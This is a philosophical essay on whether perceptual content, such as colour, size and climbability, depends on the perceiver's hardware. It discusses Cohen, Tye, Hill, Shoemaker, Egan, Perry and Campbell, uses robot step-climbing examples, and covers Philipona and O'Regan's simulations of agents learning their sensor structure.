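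There is good evidence that colour vision varies from person to person. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, cites studies in which the peak sensitivities of two of the three kinds of colour receptor tended to differ between women and men. People also gave different answers when experimenters asked them to match colours. A paint chip can look pure green to one person and bluish green to another, though both have normal colour vision on the standard tests.

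Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Michael Tye, a critic to whom Cohen replies, thinks that one experience is correct even if nobody can find out which. Cohen agrees that this is sometimes true. If two people disagree about whether a glass contains water, one of them is right even if nobody ever finds out. But he thinks the same claim would be absurd when two people disagree about whether a joke is funny, or when people moving at different speeds disagree about whether a car is going 60 miles an hour. So Tye needs a reason to think that colour is more like water than like speed.

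Tye argues that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time, which he takes to be obvious on reflection. So if grass looks red to one perceiver and green to another, at least one of them must be wrong. Cohen replies that it once seemed just as obvious that nothing could be moving and at rest at the same time, but physics showed that this is true only relative to a single frame of reference. Relationalists can accept a similar version of Tye's principle, that nothing is red and green all over for the same perceiver in the same conditions.

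This shows that Tye's principle doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't establish the second step either. Cohen supports that step by induction. He examined the most promising ways to choose a correct experience, including the standards that industry and science use for colour, and concluded that each needs some unmotivated stipulation. Tye compares the situation to a murder in a bank, where the police may know that one of three people killed the teller without having good evidence against any one of them. Cohen answers that the police have independent reasons to believe that there was a single killer, but that we have no such reasons to believe that there is a single correct experience of colour. He seems right, though as he says himself, the argument makes his view plausible without proving it.

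Tye also objects that relationalism leaves too little room for error. If a surface has whatever colour it appears to a person to have at the time, it is hard to see how that person could be wrong about it. In a well-known illusion, two squares on a drawn checkerboard are the same shade of grey but look very different because one appears to lie in a shadow. Cohen says that the squares do have different colours for the viewer in those conditions. The error is that vision also represents them as squares that would still look different if the viewer saw both under the same conditions. Tye objects that this further feature isn't the colour the squares seemed to have. Cohen replies that vision still attributes the feature to them, and they lack it. His answer allows for error, but only if vision represents how things would look in other conditions, so a simple colour detector that didn't represent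 this could hardly be wrong about colour.

Disagreement between people raises a similar problem, because "green for Ann" and "green for Bob" don't conflict. Cohen answers that speech and thought attribute coarser colours than vision does. "The lemon is yellow" means that it is yellow for the perceivers and conditions that matter in the conversation, and two speakers can disagree about that. He admits it is hard to say which perceivers matter when two people with normal vision disagree about the colour of a chip.

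Another objection is that relationalism is circular. If being red is being disposed to look red, then looking red is looking disposed to look red, and so on. Either of two answers is enough to stop this regress. Cohen denies that one can replace "red" with its definition inside "looks red", just as something can look wet without looking covered in H2O. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, answer a similar argument by allowing the replacement, though they reject the theory under attack. They point out that, on that theory, the ever longer descriptions all pick out the same property, so someone who sees that a fire engine is red has already seen the property they describe.

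Andy Egan criticises the last step, suggesting that the perceiver is part of the conditions under which a representation of colour is true, rather than part of the colour itself. Cohen objects that speed, which everyone agrees is a relation, could be treated the same way. He adds that Egan's proposal does not explain why every colour depends on the perceiver through the same factors, such as viewing distance and the state of the retina.

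### How receptors could select a property of the surface

Another way to resist the last step is to accept that several experiences can be correct but deny that colours are relations to perceivers. Byrne and Hilbert mention a family of theories, including their own, on which colours are dispositions to reflect light. A tomato's disposition to reflect mostly long wavelengths doesn't depend on whether anyone is looking.

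The two invented sensors with four bands show how this could work. In even light, the fabric that reflected the fractions (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) gives two equal readings on sensor A, but readings in the ratio 1.0 to 0.6 on sensor B. A feature behind sensor A might represent that the fabric reflects as much in bands 1 and 2 as in bands 3 and 4, while one behind sensor B might represent that it reflects more in bands 1 and 3 than in 2 and 4. Both would be true even if there were no sensors, so the sensors determine what the features represent without being part of what is represented.

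A realist could say the same about the two people who disagree over the green chip. Their receptors differ slightly, so their experiences may represent slightly different ways of reflecting light, and the chip may have both. The realist must then accept that "pure green" stands for a slightly different property in each person's vision, but relationalism also needs many properties, so it has no advantage here. Not every realist will want this answer. Tye claims that one experience is correct and the others aren't, and Cohen cites earlier work by Byrne and Hilbert alongside that claim.

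Realist and relational content are hard to tell apart while a sensor stays the same, because whatever reflects light in the right way also produces the right response in that sensor. A change reveals the difference, as it did when an engineer moved the camera to a truck. The lens of a human eye yellows with age, which alters the light that reaches the receptors. If a feature in the visual system still represents the same way of reflecting light as before, it will now sometimes be wrong, but if it represents how things look to this person now, it will be right, because they do look that way. If the person now brings home unripe fruit, that is a practical reason to count the new responses as errors, as the truck's early braking was. The case for calling them errors is much weaker when nothing depends on the colour.

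### Hill and the experiments on size

Byrne and Hilbert's kind of realism would be easiest to defend for size and shape, since hardly anyone thinks the length of a plank depends on who is looking at it. Hill argues that visual experience doesn't represent even size and shape as they are. A car looks smaller as it drives away, and a round cup looks elliptical from the side. He considers these appearances real properties of the car and the cup, but only relative to a viewpoint.

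He relies mainly on experiments in which people judged how big or how far away things really were, so the answers don't depend on what anyone means by "looks". In Carl Granrud's experiments, children aged 5 to 10 chose which of nine nearby objects was the same size as a more distant one. They tended to underestimate the distant object's size by 10% at 6.1 metres and by 16% at 61 metres. Jack Loomis asked people to make two lines equal in length. The lines met, and one ran across their view while the other ran away from them. People made the line running away 50% to 90% longer, so a length in that direction looked only about 53% to 67% as long as the same length across their view.

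Li, Phillips and Durgin asked people to walk towards one end of a line running across their view and stop when their distance from that end equalled the line's length. They stopped about 30% too far away, which for a 10-metre line would be 13 metres from the end. Hill also cites a review by Mark Wagner, in which 17 of 18 studies found that people substantially underestimated lengths running away from them.

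The simplest explanation would be that experience represents the visual angle, meaning the angle between the lines of sight to an object's two ends. Hill rejects this, because a person 30 feet away fills about half the angle of an equally tall person 15 feet away but looks much more than half as tall. He proposes that experience represents something in between, which he calls *Thouless size* after the psychologist Robert Thouless. It is a function

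$$T = F(v, d)$$

of the visual angle $v$ and information $d$ about distance. The true height would be $2d \tan(v/2)$, which stays the same as an object moves away. $F$ corrects for distance only partly, so its value falls as the object moves away, though more slowly than the angle does.

In Granrud's study, the size that children matched fell only from 90% to 84% of the true value between 6.1 and 61 metres, a drop of about 7%, while the object's visual angle fell by a factor of about ten. These results could be explained just as well by saying that the children's vision represents true size with a small error. Some children did much better by consciously allowing for distance. Hill takes this to show that thinking corrects for what experience leaves out, but thinking could equally correct a small error in a representation of true size.

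Loomis's result is harder to explain as a small error. Hill argues more generally that if experience represented true lengths, it would nearly always be wrong, often by a wide margin. He holds that the best theories of representation, including Millikan's and Neander's, don't allow such pervasive error, because a system that represents a property must at some time have carried useful information about it. This argument is more persuasive for errors that follow no pattern than for regular ones. Hill also reports that the visual system seems to multiply the angle at which one looks down at the ground by about 1.5. To someone whose eyes are 1.5 metres above the ground, the base of a tree 10 metres away would then seem to be about 6.6 metres away. But if the rest of the brain has learned to act on the enlarged angle as a sign of 10 metres, the enlargement may just be a way of encoding the distance,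 as the Fahrenheit scale is a way of encoding temperature.

Hill gives the rest of the brain a large role in handling real sizes and distances. Someone who practises throwing stones at a tree improves by learning which movements go with which appearances, without learning to make new judgments about distance. He uses this to explain how people can act successfully on experiences that don't represent true distance. A defender of a consumer-based theory could use the same fact against him, since the throw succeeds only if the tree really is at the distance the arm is set for.

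Hill's strongest argument is that a distant car and a toy car in someone's hand can look small in the same way. His theory can explain this, because the two can have the same Thouless size. Alex Byrne, like Frank Jackson before him, has suggested that for a distant car to look small is simply for it to be large and far away, but the toy is neither. Someone who thinks that experience represents true size and distance separately would have to explain the similarity in some other way, perhaps as a likeness between the brain states that represent the two cars rather than between what those states represent.

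Even if Hill is right, experience represents little about the perceiver. An object fills a certain angle as seen from a point in space, whether or not an eye has ever been there. Hill therefore calls such properties dependent on the viewpoint but not on the viewer. Human vision happens to compute the function $F$, but he compares $F$ to addition, which doesn't depend on the calculators that perform it. He likewise treats the effects of the eye's receptors as differences in which function the cells compute. The visual system then determines which viewpoint-dependent property an experience represents, but the content includes nothing about the perceiver except a location. If an engineer replaced a robot's lens without moving the camera, a cup on the table would still fill the same angle from that location, even though its image had changed size.

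## Whether perceiver-relative content can be stated without describing the hardware

On Hill's account, visual experience includes nothing about the perceiver except a location. Other perceiver-relative contents seem to need more than a location. Whether a step is low enough to climb depends on the climber's legs, and whether a paint chip looks pure blue depends on the viewer's receptors. Suppose a walking robot has a feature that represents certain steps as climbable. One could state this content by giving the length of the robot's legs and the strength of its motors, but the hardware would then be part of what the feature represents. The alternative is a statement that omits those facts, even though they affect which steps the robot can climb.

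### Disposed to look that way to whom?

Shoemaker (2002), in *Content, Character, and Color II*, imagines two people, Jack and Jill, who are equally good at perceiving colours. Both see a ripe tomato as red, but red things look to Jack the way green things look to Jill. Shoemaker also holds that what an experience is like is a matter of what it represents, so the two experiences must represent the tomato as having different properties. Since both people see its colour correctly, these properties can't be colours. He calls them *appearance properties*, because a thing has one if it appears a certain way. They have a role in ordinary vision too. When half of a table is in shadow, its halves look different, though nobody takes them to be different colours.

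An appearance property might be the property of currently producing a certain kind of experience in someone. Speaks (2009), in *Appearance properties*, points out that an object would then have the property only while someone was perceiving it, and that the property could never be present without someone representing it. Shoemaker therefore allows for a second kind of appearance property, a disposition to produce the experience. A tomato in a closed box can have this disposition, much as sugar is soluble even while dry.

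Describing the disposition still requires describing the circumstances and the observer. Shoemaker, in *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, notes that a surface may look a certain way because of how it is disposed to look in daylight, in shade, or from far away, and that the perceiver can't tell from the experience which disposition is responsible. So he suggests that experience represents a more general property, that of being disposed to look this way, under some circumstances or other, to normal observers of one or more sorts.

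This formula is so general that it's hard to see what it excludes. The tomato is disposed to produce one experience in Jack and another in Jill, and grass is disposed to do the reverse. If possible perceivers vary enough, then for any visible thing and any colour experience, there is some possible perceiver in whom the thing would produce that experience. Every visible thing then has every appearance property, a point Speaks credits to Andy Egan. Speaks adds that if everything that could have one of these properties would also have the other, it is hard to maintain that they are two properties, and the difference between what Jack and Jill represent disappears. *Shoemaker on Qualia, Phenomenal Properties and Spectrum Inversions* (2006) also argues that the theory can't describe the inverted case it was meant to allow.

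The obvious fix is to specify which perceivers count. Perhaps the tomato looks disposed to produce this experience in perceivers that have three kinds of receptor with such-and-such sensitivities. The tomato will have some of these properties and lack others, as it should, but the content now includes a description of the hardware. Shoemaker includes a little of the hardware for another reason. Michael Tye had objected that a thing might produce the right experience without having any colour, and Shoemaker answers that the experience must be produced in the way colour vision works, by light reaching the retina. Taken literally, this would prevent a robot with a camera from representing these properties. He could presumably replace "retina" with "light sensor", but the example shows how easily a description of the perceiver's anatomy can get into the content.

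According to Cohen's relationalism about colour, the content of colour experience includes "a relatively detailed specification of my visual system". Allen (2011), in *Colour Relationalism, Contextualism, and Self-Locating Contents*, objects that this specification would be pointless. Television channels display a logo because viewers switch between channels and may forget which one they are watching. People don't switch between visual systems, so they don't need a label for the current one. This objection is convincing for people but less so for a robot that changes from an ordinary camera to an infrared one at dusk, since the rest of its system may well need information about which camera a reading came from.

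One could also name the perceiver and say that the tomato is disposed to look this way to Jill. This avoids describing her receptors, but it ties the content too closely to her. If Jill had an exact twin, the twin's experience would represent something else, because it would be about the twin. Jill could also have the experience after forgetting who she was.

### Egan's centred content

Shoemaker's proposal fails in its details, as Egan argued in *Non-Standard Features* (2003), but a similar one may succeed. *Projectivism Without Error* (Egan 2009) develops it from an observation about how people locate themselves. Egan imagines Harry Potter with no memory, holding a magic map of his school that marks where everyone is. The map places Harry Potter in the west wing and Ron Weasley in the east wing. Harry still doesn't know which wing he is in, because he doesn't know whether he is Harry or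 Ron. More facts about the layout of the school wouldn't help, since he already has them all.

Egan concludes that some contents distinguish among positions within a world, and not only among ways the whole world might be. A complete way for the world to be is a *possible world*, $w$. An ordinary property such as being square determines an extension for each world, meaning the set of things that have the property there:

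$$P(w) = \{x : x \text{ is square in } w\}$$

"Nearby" doesn't determine any such set, because a thing can be near one person and far from another in the same world. It does determine a set once someone marks an individual $i$ and a time $t$. A world with this mark is a *centred world*, and

$$N(w, i, t) = \{x : x \text{ is near } i \text{ at } t \text{ in } w\}$$

Egan calls such functions "centering features". *Centred attributes* is a less confusing name here, because a perceiver attributes them to an object, rather than their being activity inside the perceiver. Speaks notes that "nearby" in this sense differs from both the property of being near Jeff Speaks and the relation of nearness between two things. Speaks asks whether it isn't odd to have this third item. It is perhaps no odder than "today", which neither names a date nor expresses a relation between dates.

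Ascribing a centred attribute to an object sets a condition that some individuals meet and others don't. If two people both represent a chair as nearby, their representations share one content, the set of all centred worlds in which the chair is near the marked individual. That content is true for the person next to the chair and false for the person across the street.

For colour, Egan uses the attribute

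$$B(w, i, t) = \{x : x \text{ is disposed at } t \text{ in } w \text{ to cause response } b \text{ in } i\}$$

where $b$ is the kind of experience the perceiver has when something looks pure blue, and the disposition concerns normal viewing conditions. Suppose a paint chip looks pure blue to Ann and greenish blue to Bob. It seems that their experiences conflict and also that neither person is wrong. With ordinary contents these can't both be the case, because if two contents conflict then at least one of them is false. With centred contents they can. Nobody is disposed to have both responses to the chip, so no single perceiver could correctly represent it in both ways, and that is the conflict. But Ann really is disposed to have the first response and Bob the second, so each is right.

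The definition of $B$ doesn't mention Ann's receptors. They matter for determining whether the chip is in $B(w, i, t)$ with Ann as the marked individual, because the answer depends on facts about Ann, which are part of the world $w$. Similarly, a sign that reads "closed today" doesn't mention a date, but anyone checking whether it is true has to know the date.

On Egan's view, a state can have centred content without the perceiver representing itself. Mitchell describes a more demanding view, on which vision represents the perceiver's own position as well as the object's, which would be a lot to ask of a simple animal or a robot. Egan's example is two dogs who both think there is a squirrel nearby. They share a state that explains why both start looking for it, and neither needs a concept of itself. For Egan, a state has centred content if its effects on behaviour suit anyone in a certain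 predicament, rather than anyone in a certain kind of world. A zebra's alarm at a lion in front of it makes running away sensible for any zebra in that position. If the content were "lion near Fred", it would give only Fred, or a zebra standing next to him, a good reason to run.

### Objections to the account of colour

The definition of $B$ mentions the response $b$, and this can make the account circular. If an experience has a certain feel because it represents an appearance property, and a thing has that property because it causes experiences with that feel, then each is explained only by the other. Speaks thinks this is incoherent if a content is partly made up of the properties it concerns. Shoemaker proposes a "package deal", which defines the experience and the property together. They are the only pair for which the experience represents the property, people have the experience when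 something looks to them the way blue things look to us in the best conditions, and a thing has the property when it causes or is disposed to cause the experience. The mention of blue things only picks out the pair, so other creatures could have the same experience while looking at something yellow. This works if there is an independent account of when two things look the same. Shoemaker gives one in terms of what a perceiver can tell apart, recognise and come to believe, though he admits that comparing the experiences of different people is harder.

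In a network, one can easily avoid the circle by identifying $b$ by its vehicle, say as activity above 0.5 along a certain direction in a certain layer, without mentioning what the activity represents. The content is then that the thing is disposed to raise my activity above 0.5 along that direction. This content no longer refers to receptors, but it still refers to the perceiver's internal activity. So Egan's method doesn't entirely free the content of colour experience from the perceiver's make-up. The method works better for climbing, because a step is climbable if the robot would end up on top of it, regardless of what happens inside the robot.

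Like Cohen's relationalism, the account may leave too little room for error. Egan avoids the worst of this problem by requiring normal viewing conditions. A white chip under a blue lamp may look pure blue to Bob, but it isn't disposed to look that way to him in normal light, so his experience is false. Egan notes another centred attribute, which concerns the perceiver's present conditions, whatever they are. An experience with that content could be wrong in a hallucination but in few other cases. Speaks thinks Egan's view still has some of the problem. Requiring normal conditions also makes the account depend on which conditions are normal, and these may differ between systems. Daylight is normal for an ordinary camera, but darkness may be normal for a night camera with its own infrared lamp.

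Colours also don't seem to involve the perceiver. The red of a tomato looks like an intrinsic feature of its skin. Shoemaker replies that an appearance property is a relation of which we perceive only one side. We see the tomato but not ourselves, so we have no impression of a relation between the two. Egan adds that "three feet away from Harry" is a familiar notion, while hardly anyone thinks or talks about what is pure blue for Harry. We are therefore likely to notice that nearness depends on the perceiver but overlook that colour does too.

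Allen uses the same fact against Egan. If colour were like nearness, people ought to be able to complete "the wall is orange" with "to me", just as they naturally expand "the beach is nearby" to "the beach is near here". But people say that a wall is orange to them only when they mean that it looks orange to them, usually to contrast that with the colour it really is. Colour is like shape in this way. A coin may look elliptical from the side, but nobody says that it is elliptical for the person at the side. Allen also notes that if one speaker says an apple is red and another says it is orange, a third person can report that they disagree about its colour, whereas speakers in different towns who say that the beach is nearby and that it isn't probably don't disagree.

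These observations concern how people talk, which Allen accepts is only indirect evidence of what they see. Egan still has to explain why language shows so little sign of a dependence on the perceiver that is built into every colour experience. The observations aren't evidence against centred content in general. "Within reach" easily passes Allen's test, since it's natural to ask "within whose reach?"

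Allen also objects to how Egan's account treats the conflict between Ann's experience and Bob's. Some people with synaesthesia see a printed "6" as both black and green in the same place. They are disposed to respond both ways in normal conditions, so on Egan's account both experiences are correct and don't conflict. Yet black and green seem as incompatible as pure blue and greenish blue. On Egan's account, two experiences conflict only if nobody can have both responses to one thing, which depends on psychology. "Climbable" and "not climbable" conflict whatever a neural network is like, but whether two responses conflict in Egan's sense depends on what training happened to produce, because two directions can be active together unless something prevents it.

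Allen's last criticism concerns what the comparison with nearness would establish. Egan wants to make sense of an old idea, which he finds in Locke and Hume, that perceivers project some qualities onto the world instead of finding them there. Allen replies that where someone is standing is a physical fact, which nobody projects onto anything. If colours were like nearness, it would be more natural to conclude that each kind of visual system makes certain properties of surfaces available to its owner. That would bring back the view that receptors select a property without being part of it. Allen seems right about this, but it doesn't matter much for the case of a robot climbing steps. Which steps the robot can climb is as much a physical fact as which beaches are near it, and the content can still be centred.

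### Concepts for acting and thoughts with a missing part

The philosopher John Campbell's idea of *causally indexical* concepts suggests how a system could have such content without representing its own measurements. What these concepts apply to depends on the user's causal powers, and using them means being ready to act or not to act. "Within reach" and "too heavy to lift" are examples. Someone who sees a cup as within reach can simply reach for it.

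This claim is about what it takes to have the concept, while Egan's is about the conditions under which a content is true, and the two fit together well. One controller might store the number 0.80 for the length of its arm in metres, estimate the distance to the cup at 0.70 metres, and compare them. Another might only have learned, from many attempts, to reach when the image looks a certain way. Both can represent the cup as within reach, and this is true in the same circumstances for both, but only the first has a separate state that stands for the length of its arm. So even if a content can be stated without describing the hardware, the system may still represent its hardware, and we have to examine its internal states to find out whether it does.

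John Perry's essay "Thought without Representation" considers people who have never left their valley or heard of anywhere else. When they believe that it is raining, the truth of their belief depends on the weather in the valley, so the belief is about the valley. But nothing in their minds has to stand for the valley, because they never need to distinguish it from other places. The valley is an unrepresented constituent of what they believe. Allen's remark about television logos applies the same reasoning to visual systems.

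On Perry's approach, when a robot represents a step as climbable, its state concerns that robot, though no part of the state stands for the robot. Perry and Egan count contents differently, though neither mentions leg length in stating them. If two robots are in the same internal state in front of the same step, Egan would say there is one content, which may be true for one robot and false for the other. Perry would say each robot's state concerns that robot, so there are two complete contents.

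Like Perry's villagers, robots may eventually need to represent something they could previously leave out, in this case their own hardware. Suppose several robots of different sizes share a map, and a large one marks a staircase as climbable. A small robot can't assume that the mark applies to it. Instead, the large robot has to report either that the staircase is climbable by robots like itself or that the steps are half a metre high. The first report mentions the large robot's hardware, and the small robot has to compare the height in the second with its own hardware.

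### Two robots and a step

William Warren's 1984 stair-climbing experiments are usually credited with finding that the highest step people can climb in the ordinary way is about 0.88 of their leg length. This example assumes that the same ratio applies to robots, though the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. A robot with legs 0.8 metres long can then climb a step of up to 0.88 × 0.8, or about 0.70 metres, and a robot with legs 0.4 metres long can climb one of about 0.35 metres. If both robots represent a half-metre step as climbable, the content is the same, but it is true for the first robot and false for the second.

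It may look as if 0.88 and the length of the legs have got into the content after all, but they are only a way of working out which steps satisfy it. Compare three contents that the feature in the long-legged robot could have:

- the step is at most 0.70 metres high;
- the step is at most 0.88 of the length of my legs;
- I can climb the step.

As long as the robot is in good condition, all three contents are true of the same steps. Suppose a worn hip motor prevents the robot from climbing anything over half a metre, and it comes to a 0.6-metre step. The first two contents are still true of the step, but the third is false. The second is centred because it mentions "my legs", but it also describes the hardware, whereas the third is centred without describing the hardware. A centred content can therefore leave out the hardware, but doesn't have to.

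A controller could get such judgments right without estimating any length at all. Dividing the formula for the height of an object's image, $h = FH/Z$, by the one for how far its base is below the horizon, $d = FC/Z$, gives

$$\frac{h}{d} = \frac{H}{C}$$

The focal length and the distance cancel, so the image gives the height of the step as a fraction of the height of the camera. Suppose that on both robots the camera is twice as high as the legs are long, at 1.6 metres and 0.8 metres. The highest climbable step is then 0.44 camera heights for either robot, and a network that responds when $h/d$ is below 0.44 will be right on both. The hardware has shaped the network, since 0.44 reflects the proportions of these bodies, but the network does not need a state that represents leg length.

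This also shows when such a network will fail. If the short robot carries its camera on a mast, 1.6 metres above the ground, the limit should be 0.22. If the limit stays at 0.44, the network will accept steps of up to 0.70 metres, as it does on the large robot. A network that estimates distance makes errors for a similar reason when someone moves its camera from a car to a truck.

### Three changes of hardware

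The proposals are easiest to compare by changing the hardware and asking what each implies about a feature's content.

In one case, an engineer swaps the red and blue channels of a camera and leaves the network unchanged. Before the swap, one of the network's features is active for ripe tomatoes and makes a robot arm put them in a crate. Afterwards, the same feature is active for blue bottle caps, and the arm puts those in the crate instead.

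In another case, identical weights run in the long-legged robot and in the short one with the mast. Both robots face a step half a metre high. Their images are the same, so the same feature is active in both, and both try to climb the step.

In the remaining case, an engineer replaces a sensor with a different one that keeps all the same distinctions, and adds a converter that turns the new readings back into the old form. Everything after the converter then works as before. The converter is needed because keeping the same distinctions is not enough. Swapping two channels also keeps them, since any two lights that gave different readings before the swap still do afterwards. The tomato case went wrong because nothing later in the system allowed for the change.

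In the table's verdicts, "error" means that the feature's content is false of the cap in the first case and false of the step, for the short robot, in the second. For colour, each proposal concerns what a thing is disposed to make the feature do, except where the table mentions a property of the object. For the steps, each proposal concerns who can climb them.

| What the content concerns | Camera channels swapped | Same weights, shorter legs | New sensor with converter |
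|---|---|---|---|
| Some possible perceiver | Same content, no error | Same content, no error | Same content, no error |
| Perceivers with the original hardware | Same content, error | Same content, no error | Same content, no error |
| Perceivers with the system's present hardware | Changed content, no error | Different content, error | Changed content, no error |
| A property of the object, set by training | Same content, error | Same content, no error | Same content, no error |
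| The marked individual (Egan) | Same content, no error | Same content, error | Same content, no error |
| An unrepresented constituent (Perry) | Same content, no error | Different content, error | Same content, no error |
| What the user of the concept can do (Campbell) | Does not apply | Same content, error | Same content, no error |

If a feature's content is defined relative to some possible perceiver, that content is true of everything, so the feature can never be wrong about anything. Such content can't explain why the arm picks up one thing and not another.

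If the content of the robot's features includes a description of its present hardware, then installing the new sensor changes that content, even though the robot acts as it did before and responds to the same things. This result is strange. One could avoid it by describing the hardware only in terms of what it can tell apart, but then it's no longer clear that one is describing the hardware. Including the original hardware instead also avoids it, but creates a worse problem when the legs change. If the feature represents the step as climbable by robots with the original, longer legs, then the robot with shorter legs represents the step correctly even though it falls off when it tries to climb.

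Centred content works much better for the legs example. The short robot has misrepresented the step as one that it can climb. The two robots also have something in common, which explains why they behave alike. But Egan's account of colour implies that nothing has gone wrong when the channels are swapped. The bottle cap is now disposed to make the feature active in this robot, so the feature is correct, even though the crate is filling with caps. Perry's approach has the same implication if the content is about the robot's response, because it is still the same robot.

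A defender of Egan could say that a camera with swapped channels is not in normal condition, which would make the feature false of the cap. But the defender would then have to say which condition is normal, and the likely answer is the one in which the channels are connected as they were during training. Stating the content would therefore still require describing the hardware, as part of defining "normal".

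The two features seem to need different treatment. The tomato feature guides a process that succeeds only with tomatoes, so there is good reason to say that it represents something about the objects themselves, which the original camera helped to select, and that it is now wrong. The climbing feature guides a process whose success depends on the robot's body, so its content should depend on the body too. It doesn't follow that the content should also depend on the sensor. If the engineer tampers with the long-legged robot's camera so that high steps look low, the robot will try to climb steps that it can't, and its climbing feature will be in error because the feature's content concerns what the robot can do.

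A person whose receptors change is a harder case, because people care about colours for reasons other than sorting fruit. Someone choosing bedroom paint may care only about how it will look to her. If a feature existed to serve that purpose, Egan's verdict would be the natural one.

### Why a feature has the content it has

This leaves open how the climbing feature came to represent steps as climbable. In a robot that has always had the same legs, the feature is active for the same steps whether we describe them as up to 0.70 metres high, up to 0.44 camera heights high, or low enough for the robot to climb. To choose among these three contents, we have to look at how the feature developed and what uses it. If training rewarded the network for getting to the top and penalised it for falling, that is a reason to think the content is about climbing. If the network learned from photographs that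 people had labelled with heights in metres, and a separate program compares its estimate with the robot's limit, the content is more likely to be a height.

The first of these explanations mentions the legs. Training selected this feature because it was active for steps that the robot climbed, given the length of its legs and the strength of its motors. With other legs, the same training would have produced a different limit in the network, or perhaps a different feature. Egan's own condition for centred content also depends on the body. A state has such a content because it makes its owner behave in ways that suit a certain predicament, and the behaviour that suits a robot in front of a step depends on what its legs can do.

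The hardware can also explain why a system cannot get a centred content right. Suppose engineers train one network on many robots with legs of different lengths, all with the camera at 1.6 metres, and give it only the camera image, with no legs in view. For a step of half a metre, the right answer is "climbable" on some robots and "not climbable" on others, though the images are the same. The network has to give the same answer every time, just as it would for two lights that are metamers for its sensor. If it represents the step as climbable, it will be wrong on the robots with short legs. The statement "I can climb this" would be the same for every robot, but to judge it correctly on all of them the network would need another input that varies with the legs, such as readings from the joints as the robot walks.

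## What a system can learn about its own sensors and body

Joint readings could help a robot judge which steps it can climb, but nothing in the numbers indicates that they come from joints. Similarly, nothing in pixel values indicates that they come from a camera. A system therefore has to work out what it can about its own hardware from unlabelled inputs and the commands it sends.

### What survives a change of encoding

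Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, consider an algorithm connected to an unknown body in an unknown world. It sends out motor commands $M$ and receives sensor inputs

$$S = \varphi(M, E)$$

where $E$ is the state of the environment. The algorithm never receives $E$ itself. The function $\varphi$ combines the effects of the body, the sensors and the physics of the world.

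Suppose an engineer changes how the inputs are written down, for example by cubing every number or shuffling their order. A one-to-one change like this is a *recoding*. It can alter every input, but it loses no information. To find what stays the same, Philipona and colleagues consider one-to-one transformations $f$ that turn each combination of command and environment into another combination. They collect the ones that never affect the input:

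$$\Gamma(\varphi) = \{f : \varphi(f(M,E)) = \varphi(M,E) \text{ for all } M, E\}$$

For example, if an animal's head and everything around it move one centimetre to the left, its senses receive the same input as before, so this combined movement belongs to $\Gamma(\varphi)$.

Their theorem is that two sensory laws $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ have the same set $\Gamma$ exactly when one is a recoding of the other. A transformation that swaps two situations and leaves everything else alone belongs to $\Gamma(\varphi)$ exactly when the two situations match, meaning that they produce the same input. $\Gamma(\varphi)$ is therefore equivalent to a complete list of matching pairs, much like a list of metamers. If two laws have the same list, each input that occurs under one corresponds to exactly one input under the other, and this correspondence is the recoding. Conversely, a recoding can't make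 equal inputs different or different inputs equal, so it leaves the list unchanged.

Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a light sensor in a world that contains a single point of light. One sensor might read 100 at a distance of one metre and 25 at two metres. Another might read 10 and 5, and a third might give lower readings in brighter light. But any one sensor gives the same reading at every point on a sphere centred on the light. The spheres are the same for all three sensors, so a system can't tell from the spheres which sensor it has or how wide any sphere is in metres.

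The two invented sensors with four bands show that $\Gamma$ contains some information about a sensor, because the lights that match for sensor A differ from those that match for sensor B, and so $\Gamma$ differs too. Replacing sensor A's two readings with their sum and difference doesn't change which lights match, so it doesn't change $\Gamma$.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find $\Gamma$, which involves changes to an environment that the algorithm never receives. Philipona and colleagues therefore look for transformations that act separately on the command and the environment:

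$$\varphi(g_1(M), g_2(E)) = \varphi(M, E)$$

The algorithm can detect these by comparing the input changes its actions cause with those that occur while it holds its command constant.

### The simulated rat

The method was tested on a simulated rat's head with 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, one sound sensor in each ear and eight whiskers. A random matrix mixed these 90 signals into 300 inputs, so that no single input came from an identifiable eye or whisker. Another 300 motor outputs controlled 16 parameters. Six set the position and orientation of the head, and each eye had five more, three for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids. The surroundings consisted of nine points of light.

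In the first stage, the lights stayed still while the algorithm varied its commands around one posture. The resulting changes in input had 14 dimensions, two fewer than the number of control parameters. In each eye, widening the pupil and opening the eyelids both just let in more light, so the two controls added only one dimension, and the algorithm could not discover that they were separate devices.

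In the second stage, the algorithm kept its command constant while the lights moved. The changes of input now had 27 dimensions, three for each light. If these had not overlapped with the 14 dimensions of change the rat could produce itself, the two sets together would have had 14 + 27 = 41 dimensions. They had only 35, so there are six independent ways in which the rat and its surroundings can produce the same change. When the simulation carried out the corresponding commands, the whole head moved rigidly, as one would expect, since a rigid object can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. The other eight dimensions of control must be the direction of each eye and the amount of light it lets in.

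An algorithm that began with 300 unlabelled numbers found how many independent effects its commands had and which commands moved its sensors as a unit. An earlier letter, *Is there something out there?*, had shown only that an algorithm could find the number of dimensions.

The method relies on several assumptions. While the sensors are still, the inputs must distinguish every change in the surroundings, so a rat with too few cells would fail. The simulated inputs followed the commands without delay. The experimenters also kept the lights still during the first stage, so the algorithm didn't have to work out when the world was at rest.

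The simulation also demonstrated only part of the theory. It found the six movements for only one posture and one arrangement of lights, and only as arbitrary mixtures of shifts and turns. To separate shifts from turns, the algorithm would have to test whether the order of two movements matters, since two shifts have the same result in either order and two turns usually don't. Philipona and colleagues hadn't completed this step, and they left open whether an algorithm could then discover how its body divides into jointed parts.

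Other simulations show how much the results depend on the body. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), a flat agent moves a small retina around inside its body. Its only measure of the retina's position comes from eight internal sensors, which distort distances. When its surroundings shift, the agent pairs internal readings from before and after the shift at which the retina receives the same light. The resulting table of pairs is the same for any scene that shifts by the same amount, so the agent can recognise a displacement regardless of what has moved. Because its retina can't rotate, the agent treats an object's position as spatial but the object's orientation as a property more like colour. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent whose retina could turn as well as shift. This agent learned a structure shaped like a plane combined with a circle, where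 the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation.

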